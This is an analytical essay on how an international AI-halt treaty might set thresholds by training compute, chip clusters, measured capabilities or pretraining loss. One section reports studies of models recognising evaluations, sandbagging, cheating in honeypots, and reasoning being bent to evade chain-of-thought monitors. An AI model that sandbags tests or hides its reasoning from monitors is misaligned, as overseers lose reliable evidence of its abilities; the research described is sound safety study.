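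No count will be exact. The European Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30 per cent and lets companies calculate from either the model's design or the chips. In one of its examples, a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 hours of H100 time, or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips achieved half their peak. A 30 per cent margin is harmless when crossing the threshold only means extra paperwork. But under a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, a developer could report 9 × 10^23 in good faith and actually use 1.17 × 10^24. Drafters could allow for this by applying the limit to the top of the estimate's range, which would cap planned runs at about 7.7 × 10^23.

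Casper and colleagues also suggest a separate threshold for money spent. Training text written by people costs a lot but uses almost no compute, while text generated by machines costs little but uses a lot of compute, so each threshold would catch some projects that the other missed. A cost limit would cause problems in an international agreement, because wages and electricity prices differ between countries and a state could subsidise either.

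### Faster multiplication and the operations it saves

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The standard method uses n^3 multiplications to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen discovered a method that divides each matrix into four blocks and uses seven block multiplications instead of eight, though it needs some extra additions. Applying his method once leaves 7/8 of the multiplications, and applying it again to each block multiplication leaves 49/64, or about 77 per cent.

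In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof, formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that the fastest possible methods for multiplying two very large n × n matrices need a number of operations that grows about as fast as n^2.25. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, had already shown how to construct methods that come arbitrarily close to this rate. For n = 10,000, n^3 is 10^12 and n^2.25 is 10^9, so a negotiator might fear that developers could soon do the same training with a thousandth of the counted operations.

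That fear is misplaced, at least for now. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become ever larger, and that the result does not change practical computing. The exponent leaves out constant factors, which can outweigh the savings at any size that people use. OpenAI's lower bound is more helpful to a drafter because it holds at every size. Under this bound, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 5 × 10^8, so even a perfect exact method could not reduce the standard count at that size by more than a factor of 2,000.

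The savings available today are much smaller. In *FalconGEMM*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran Strassen's method and similar ones on several kinds of chip and beat the manufacturers' standard software by 8 to 18 per cent. Most of their results exceeded the chips' rated peak speed because the researchers counted the operations that the standard method would have needed, rather than the smaller number the chips performed. The time chips spend combining blocks and moving them through memory can also cancel out the savings in arithmetic. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a first attempt at one level of Strassen's method took two to three times as long as ordinary multiplication. An improved version cut the time for the affected steps by about 11 per cent when running a finished model.

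MIRI's definition counts operations performed, so a developer who did the same training with fewer operations would have a lower total. If a developer applied one level of Strassen's method to every matrix multiplication, a run of 10^24 counted operations would do the work of 1.14 × 10^24 standard ones. Two levels would raise that to 1.31 × 10^24. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives the standard figure whatever method the chips use, so a developer and an inspector could reach different totals for the same run without either making a mistake.

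Drafters could settle this by extending the rule that Scher and colleagues use for number formats. A run's total would be the number of operations performed or the number that the standard method would need, whichever was higher. Repeated calculations would still count, because the chips perform them. A better way of multiplying discovered during standby would not loosen the limit, though negotiators can deal with few other kinds of technical progress so simply in advance.

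### Counting by run or by facility

Suppose a company trains one model in five data centres, and each contributes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice MIRI's limit, so the training is unlawful if the limit applies to the whole run but lawful if it applies to each facility separately. The facility rule is easier to apply, because an inspector needs only the records of one building. To apply the limit to a run, somebody has to know what the other four sites are used for and that all five are training the same model.

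The choice would matter little if large models could train only in one place. Chips that share a training run must repeatedly exchange the adjustments they have calculated, and for years this required very fast cables inside a single building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected advances in distributed training to let many data centres effectively act as one. They therefore recommended tracking chips over searching for hidden data centres, and thought inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small sites. They thought companies would still prefer a few large sites if there were no restrictions. But a halt based on facilities would give developers a reason to spread their training out.

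Groups of volunteers and small companies have since trained models across the open internet. INTELLECT-1, an early example, had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model in a run substantially larger than any earlier one of this kind, in both model size and compute. If it also used a trillion tokens, it took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The model scored competitively with those trained in ordinary data centres, although anyone could contribute chips and the participants had no reason to trust each other.

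*Agora* (2026) describes an even less centralised project. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most using consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. The formula gives about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Although machines kept failing, the model's error fell almost exactly as it did in a comparison run at a single site. Spreading a run across many sites doesn't necessarily produce a worse model, so drafters can't justify a facility rule by arguing that distributed training works too poorly to matter.

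These runs are far smaller than those at the frontier. Covenant-72B probably used hundreds or thousands of times less compute than the largest runs of 2026. Internet-wide training therefore doesn't yet threaten a ban at 10^27 FLOP, but a project only two or three times larger than Covenant-72B would exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues combine the two kinds of definition. Their ban on training applies to the run, wherever it takes place. A separate rule about groups of chips determines which hardware must be in declared buildings where inspectors can watch it. A state could comply with the chip rule and still break the training ban, for example by letting five declared data centres train one model that was too large.

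A third option is to count compute by finished model. Under the European Commission's rules, a developer who combines the weights of several models must add together the compute that trained all of them. It then doesn't matter where the training took place. But whoever enforces a halt has to identify prohibited training while it is happening, when the developer may not yet have decided which models to combine. The rule works best alongside a definition by run, to help decide whether separate pieces of training belonged together.

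### The covered chip cluster

MIRI calls a group of chips large enough to require monitoring a *covered chip cluster*. Scher and colleagues define it as any set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. One H100 performs 989 × 10^12 operations per second in 16-bit format and has 80 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory, so a cluster is covered if it exceeds either 15,824 × 10^12 operations per second or 1,280 GB.

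Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Three servers with eight H100s each form a covered cluster if they are in the same building, even if no cable joins them. An internet connection outside a data centre is normally slower than 25 Gbit/s, so gamers' computers in separate homes on one street should not count as a cluster. The third condition has no minimum speed, so chips in different countries that work together over slow connections do count as one.

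The speed limit follows from the training limits. At full speed in 16-bit format, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, so 10^24 operations would take 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days. Real training never reaches full speed, but Scher and colleagues also get two years by assuming that training uses 8-bit numbers, which double the H100's speed, and that the chips achieve half of that higher speed. They consider two years long enough to make a prohibited run on unmonitored chips impractical.

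The two-year margin doesn't apply to post-training an existing model, for which the limit is 10^23 FLOP. The same chips would reach that in 73 days. The margin also depends on the number format, because the draft measures clusters and runs differently. It weights a cluster's speed by bit length, so a chip that doubles its speed each time the length of the numbers is halved has the same rating in every format. But it counts a run's operations without weighting them. A cluster of such future chips, exactly at the limit and training at full speed with 4-bit numbers, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months. If such short numbers made each operation less useful, the count would overstate the developer's gain, but the comfortable gap between the two limits would still be gone.

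Scher and colleagues included a memory limit specifically to prevent illicit distributed training. In many forms of distributed training, each site keeps a complete copy of the model and the extra values needed to update it. A common method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site at the 1,280 GB limit could hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters, before allowing for intermediate results. Adding more sites of the same size would speed up training but would not make room for a larger model. A speed limit alone would not cap model size in this way, because chips of similar speed can have different amounts of memory. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, at 141 GB, so ten of them exceed the memory limit but stay well below the speed limit.

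Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough to address distributed training. If it failed, governments could reduce the size of cluster that people may keep unmonitored, but this would require more intrusive tracking. MIRI mentions eight H100s as a possible next step. The memory limit will also affect more people over time. If ordinary computers gain memory during a long standby period, a limit that now affects almost no individuals could come to cover equipment in small offices.

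The wording also leaves a small gap at exactly 16 H100-equivalents. The definition covers sets with more than 16, while the article on chip consolidation describes unmonitored sets as having less than 16. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so two ordinary servers would total exactly 16. The final text should specify which rule applies.

### Whose run it is

When a run crosses borders, somebody has to be responsible for reporting and stopping it. MIRI's draft bars each state from conducting prohibited training or letting "any entity within its jurisdiction" do so. This is clear enough for a company with one headquarters and one data centre. But if a company based in one state rents chips in two others, all three states could plausibly have jurisdiction, over the company or the machines. If each state counted only the training done on its own territory, a run of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP divided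 equally among them would look like three lawful runs of 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

Pluralis-8B is a harder case because no single organisation owned or directed the cluster that trained it. Casper and colleagues treat several legal entities as one developer if they have a formal partnership, but strangers who join through software have no such partnership. Casper and colleagues recognise that detailed standards will have to deal with crowdsourced projects, but leave the solution to others.

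A run like this one would apparently be unlawful under MIRI's draft, though that may be an accident of drafting. At 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, it is far below the ban's threshold but above the level at which American and Chinese inspectors must approve a run in person "at the training facility", and this run had no such facility. The contributors' machines were also cooperating on one workload, so they would count as a covered cluster if their combined rated speed exceeded 16 H100s. Over 40 days they averaged the equivalent of about 7.5 H100s at full speed. They were therefore over the limit, and should all have been in a declared building, unless they achieved nearly half their rated speed, which would be high for consumer cards connected over the internet.

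Negotiators may accept that result, since nobody can be ordered to pause a run that has no owner. If they want to permit small projects of this kind, they will need to name someone who can seek approval. Pluralis-8B's operators ran a few of the machines themselves, and someone had designed the protocol that contributors followed, so the people who set up a run could be responsible for declaring its total size. Every state with participating chips would need a duty to stop the part of a prohibited run on its own territory, judging it by the size of the whole run. A volunteer with one graphics card can't be expected to know that size, so it would be reasonable to penalise volunteers only if they continued after an official notice.

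## Measured capabilities as the dividing line

Even an exact count of training FLOP doesn't show inspectors what the finished model can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of measured or predicted ability above which an agreement covers a model, or the training that produces it. Negotiators might choose the ability to carry out an AI research project without human help, or to break into a well-defended computer network. The agreement would then cover a dangerous model however little compute its developer used, and exclude a huge model that can do neither.

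The main objection, that nobody can test a model before it exists, matters more for some prohibitions than for others. The agreement could ban training intended to reach the capability, ban training predicted to reach it, or let training begin and require it to stop once tests show the capability.

### Intentions, predictions and tests

Suppose an agreement covers models that can do AI research unaided, and a company plans a large training run to build a better programming assistant. Its engineers estimate a 10 per cent chance that the model will also be able to do such research. Halfway through the run, the model gains that ability.

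A ban on training intended to produce the capability would allow the whole run, because the company wanted something else. A ban on training predicted to produce it would have to specify a probability. The company could not start if the ban covered any run with more than a 5 per cent chance of reaching the capability, but it could if the ban covered only runs that would probably reach it. A ban on continuing once the capability appears would let the company start and make it stop halfway, by which time it would have a model with the prohibited capability.

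The objection doesn't apply to a rule about intentions, since a plan exists before the model does. But a company building an automated AI researcher could tell inspectors it was building a programming tool. A rule about predicted capabilities also applies before training, but it is only as reliable as the forecasts. The developer has the best data for forecasting a model's capabilities and the strongest motive to understate them, so someone else would have to check its forecasts.

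The objection still holds for a rule about continuing, but such a rule is meant to limit the damage. During training, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which testers can examine while the run pauses. Abilities tend to improve with each multiplication of compute rather than each fixed addition, so it would make sense to test whenever the compute doubles. Ten doublings take a run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the developer could overshoot the line by at most the ability gained in one doubling. The final checkpoint might still be over the line, and, as Barnett points out, a state can't prove that it has destroyed every copy. Negotiators would therefore have to set the line well below the ability they fear.

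### MIRI's definition of superintelligence

MIRI's treaty text defines artificial superintelligence by capability, as any AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

No tester could establish that a model meets this definition. A partial demonstration, such as taking over a simulated power grid, does not show whether the whole plan would work. Whether a model qualifies also depends on conditions outside the laboratory, because a model could do far more harm where AI already runs the factories and armies. Two states could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the model was a superintelligence. The definition also excludes a model that could do AI research unaided but could not defeat humanity, although such a model might build one that could. MIRI covers that case with a separate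 term, "dangerous AI activities", which includes the earlier steps towards superintelligence.

Under the treaty, a developer that exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to create a superintelligence. This presumption makes the definition usable, because an inspector needs only a FLOP count and a list of authorisations. The wording leaves no obvious room for rebuttal, so a company that broke the limit to train a weather model could not defend itself by proving what the model was for. It should have asked for an exemption first. The rule is harsh, but it makes disguising one project as another pointless.

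The presumption would not cover a developer who announced that it was trying to build a superintelligence with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just below the level at which MIRI's oversight begins. Inspectors would have to rely on the treaty's restrictions on research. Drafters could add a ban on openly pursuing superintelligence at any scale. It would stop only developers who admitted what they were doing, but it would have very little downside.

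### One scale for many tests

MIRI's definition states the treaty's purpose but uses compute as the measure. Negotiators who want to measure ability itself need a scale. Researchers usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed scoring method. Each benchmark can compare models only within a narrow range of ability, because weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100 per cent on an easy one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time.

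Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model has one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which determines how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The model's expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This formula gives an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 per cent, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues gathered 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then used a standard fitting procedure to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

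On WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, the researchers fixed the difficulty at 0 and the slope at 1. GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, should score 83 per cent, and GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 93 per cent. On an imaginary harder test with a difficulty of 2.6 and a slope of 4, the same models would score 2 and 55 per cent. The same capability gap of 1.05 units therefore corresponds to a predicted difference of 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and 53 on the harder test.

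The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. The size of the unit is arbitrary too. The public index uses larger numbers than the paper, and the leading models of 2026 score above 160. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI had calculated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year.

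### Could a treaty name a score?

An agreement could prohibit training any model that would score above a threshold such as 180, but it would also have to specify the edition of the index. The November newsletter put GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points above Lee's figure. That difference equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate, and a change that size could move a model near the threshold across it without further training. Freezing the list of benchmarks would prevent this, but models would eventually reach the maximum score on the frozen tests. If negotiators adopted an index that is still being updated, a private research group could change the scope of an international prohibition by adding a benchmark.

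A single number also leaves out differences between models. A line at 165 would have covered GPT-6 Astra but not Fable 5.1, although Lee reports that Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164. Software engineering probably matters more for automating AI research than mathematics, in which GPT-6 Astra led. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully represent what a model can do. A small model that was good only at designing viruses would presumably score badly on an index of general tests, however dangerous it was.

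A limit defined by a reference model might last longer than one defined by a score. Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting differences on their scale by comparing them with familiar ones, such as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. An agreement could likewise prohibit training anything more capable than a reference model that the technical body can still test. When a benchmark became too easy to distinguish between models, testers could give a new one to both the reference model and the model being checked, and the scale's arbitrary zero point would not affect the comparison. The reference model's owner would have to keep it available for decades, with rival states watching.

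Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to the whole idea of a capability scale because no measure of AI has a unit like the degree Celsius, which always represents the same amount of change. This matters less for a threshold than for claims about the speed of progress, because a threshold requires only that testers can tell which of two models is more capable. But it matters a good deal for the safety margin, because negotiators who set the line ten points below the dangerous level can't know how much ability those ten points represent.

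### How named tests age

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. Later that year, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were well beyond existing models, though they suspected they had overestimated the difficulty because few models had scored well on them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between the strongest models.

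If an agreement signed in July 2025 had set its line at 50 per cent on Tier 4, ten times the best score at the time, a model would have passed it within 14 months. Activating the halt after that would have prohibited training any model as good at mathematics as one that already existed, whether or not that skill was dangerous. Negotiators could not have fixed this by raising the line, because almost no room remained above it.

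ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in interactive environments, became outdated even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A limit of 80 per cent would have banned the model only if it was tested on the adapted setup. A treaty that names a test would therefore have to specify the software around the model and how much the tester may spend on each attempt.

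A scale with no maximum should last longer. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. At that rate, a limit set at ten times the best existing model's time horizon would last about 13 months, and the best time horizon would grow 512-fold during three years of standby.

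The measurement also becomes less precise as models improve, because testers run out of tasks that are long enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody could have said with confidence whether that model complied with a 24-hour limit. The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. With such an error, a measured horizon of 12 hours could really be about 5 or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the measure is more reliable for tracking the field than for judging a particular model.

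Equal steps on this scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The abilities that are hardest to measure

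METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The team added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, the researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

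Models are improving fastest where a computer can check the answer, since reinforcement learning needs a reliable grader. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. A treaty test also needs a reliable grader. Rival states can accept a computer's check of whether a program runs, but they could argue indefinitely about whether a research idea is good. The abilities that are easiest to write into a treaty are therefore those in which models are furthest ahead, and a line based on them could cover models that lack the judgement to do research alone.

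Several comparisons with ordinary work suggest that this gap is large. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject about half of the code that passes the automatic tests in a popular programming benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that analysts infer from index scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

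These results are evidence against basing the line on test scores alone, but they don't show that models above such a line are safe. Hacking has a checkable result, so a model might be very dangerous at it while remaining mediocre at working with people.

### How much warning forecasts and checkpoints give

Supporters of capability lines answer the main objection by pointing out that developers can forecast a large model's abilities from smaller runs and can test checkpoints during training.

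The S-shaped curve explains why forecasting is difficult on hard tests. On the imaginary test with a difficulty of 2.6, a model with a capability of 1.0 would answer about two questions in a thousand correctly, GPT-4 would answer 18, and GPT-5 would answer about 550. A developer who had tested only the two weaker models on a hundred questions would have seen almost no sign that GPT-5 would score so high. A composite scale helps, because the developer can measure smaller models on easier benchmarks and then extrapolate their capability. (Pretraining loss, which also falls smoothly, might substitute for tests.) But converting that capability into a score on the hard test requires knowing the test's difficulty, which is most uncertain before any model has done well on it.

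Forecasts for the whole field have recently been too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Developers know more about their own next run than Cotra could know about everyone's, but a prediction rule written in 2025 around the existing trend would still have allowed runs it was meant to stop.

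Checkpoints give firmer evidence, and outsiders can learn a good deal from them before a developer releases the model. METR (2026) tested an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its conclusions on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

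In a halt, however, testers would have to show that a checkpoint is below the line, which is harder than showing what it can do. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit. It concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident judgement would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Drafters have to decide what happens after such a result. A shortage of hard tests favours the developer if training may continue unless testers prove danger, but it could halt almost everything at the frontier if training must stop unless they prove safety.

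Testers also depend on what the company lets them see and publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. This problem would be worse between the United States and China, because the state asking for the evidence would be the one most able to benefit from it.

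### Models that recognise a test

A test result is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In November 2026 METR summarised an investigation by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who had AI agents explore 36 evaluations of capability and 19 of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a honeypot, designed to tempt them to misbehave.

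A model could undermine a capability threshold by recognising an ability test and failing it on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Recognising a test is a precondition for sandbagging, but it isn't evidence that models do it. The available evidence is mostly about conduct rather than ability. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in a honeypot with a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work, which took a few days and used a single environment, very tentative.

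Anthropic's own inspection of its models' internal states points to the same conclusion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post also criticises Anthropic for not estimating the size or direction of the effect.

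*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models at OpenAI all did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for substantially raised or lowered its success, depending on whether the stated purpose was right. Two honest laboratories could get different results from the same checkpoint because their tests looked different to the model, so a treaty would need a common procedure as well as a common test.

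### Who favours capability lines

The most detailed recent case for capability measurements comes from Lifland and colleagues, who want to slow the arrival of dangerous abilities without giving up all progress. In one of their options, companies would have to devote perhaps 70 per cent of their compute to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to safety work that they publish. The government would measure frontier capabilities and adjust these shares if progress was too fast. Lifland and colleagues suggest measuring with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, plus some private benchmarks to make gaming harder. The government could correct shares set wrongly because of a measurement error at the next measurement, whereas in a halt an error could let a prohibited model be built.

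Private benchmarks would also help less in a halt. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from raising a score by training on them, but a developer facing a ban wants a low score, and deliberately failing a secret test is no harder than failing a public one.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes assessing companies at regular intervals as more promising than testing each model at release. METR has already examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An essay from January 2025, listed in METR's *Updates*, explains that models can be dangerous before their public release. A company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, so a capability line that applied only at release would come too late.

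Even those who would rather judge models by their abilities often rely on FLOP, as MIRI does, or combine it with tests, as Heim and Koessler do. Lifland and colleagues also propose capping the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research. Their best guess is to enforce the cap without tests, by allowing companies to use only models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. An auditor can check a date far more easily than an ability, but the capability this rule permitted would depend on how far the field had advanced by that earlier date.

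## Pretraining loss as the dividing line

Pretraining loss measures the model itself, as a capability test does, but nobody has to write tasks or grade answers. A computer compares the model's predictions with text it was not trained on and calculates a single number, which falls as the predictions improve. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using pretraining loss to pace AI development, and Anthropic replied in December with its own data and a list of objections.

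### Predicting one word

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next word. After doing this for each word, the tester averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. The table shows two imaginary models.

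| Word to predict | Model A's probability | Negative log | Model B's probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 5% | 3.00 | 6% | 2.81 |
| like | 40% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | **2.07** | | **1.71** |

Model B has the lower loss because it gave every correct word a higher probability. A perfect prediction would add nothing to the total, while a probability of 1 per cent would add 4.6. Researchers also call this average the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it expresses the model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices. At a loss of 0.69 the perplexity is 2, so the model is on average as unsure of each token as someone guessing a coin toss.

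A loss limit adjusts to better training methods without anyone amending it. Suppose that training with 10^24 FLOP reaches a certain loss when states sign an agreement, and that the compute needed for that loss then falls threefold a year. After three years of standby, a developer can reach the same loss with 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would let the developer continue far past that loss, whereas a loss limit would stop the run there. A loss limit also avoids most disputes about counting compute, because it applies to the result regardless of whether the run took place in five buildings, repeated some calculations or used a faster way of multiplying.

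Loss also falls smoothly during training, so a developer can predict it from small runs, check it at every checkpoint and stop close to the line.

### OpenAI's proposal and figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) argues that developers should adopt perplexity as a common metric to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki regards pretraining as building a compressor of data, and thinks progress on better compressors is key to understanding progress in AI. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Companies would therefore lift these limits themselves as they reached the milestones, whereas a halt needs a limit that stays in place.

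Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would help its competitors, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the matching perplexities added.

| Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
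| about 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | A window in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities |

OpenAI measured these losses on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to the data from 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one, so a limit that seemed years away when negotiators chose it could apply within months.

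Nothing in the figures shows why a loss of 0.70 should be more dangerous than one of 0.76. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Any loss limit that negotiators chose would be a gamble, much as MIRI says a FLOP limit is.

Two months earlier, in September, Pachocki (2026) had given a reason to watch pretraining in particular in *An Alien Mind*. To monitor its models, OpenAI relies heavily on reading their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Pachocki reported that better pretraining was making models much smarter even without written reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, according to OpenAI, so loss measures roughly the part of a model's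 ability that this monitoring misses.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is eager to work on shared measures, with the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. However, he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Developers can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. And a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

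Kaplan supports the claim about reinforcement learning with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The scores of OpenAI's models differ even more.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
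| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement that banned pretraining below a loss of 0.90 would have permitted o3 and prohibited GPT-4.5, although o3 was more capable by 12 points. Mowshowitz notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed OpenAI to make most of that period's progress.

Pachocki's own September essay gives some support to Kaplan's worry about pushing developers towards reinforcement learning. Pachocki warns that a model whose thoughts seem aligned can learn to bend them to suit its goal if developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives. A loss limit reduces capability that monitors can't read, but it risks increasing training that gives models a reason to misbehave. The choice between the two men's positions depends partly on which of these dangers is worse.

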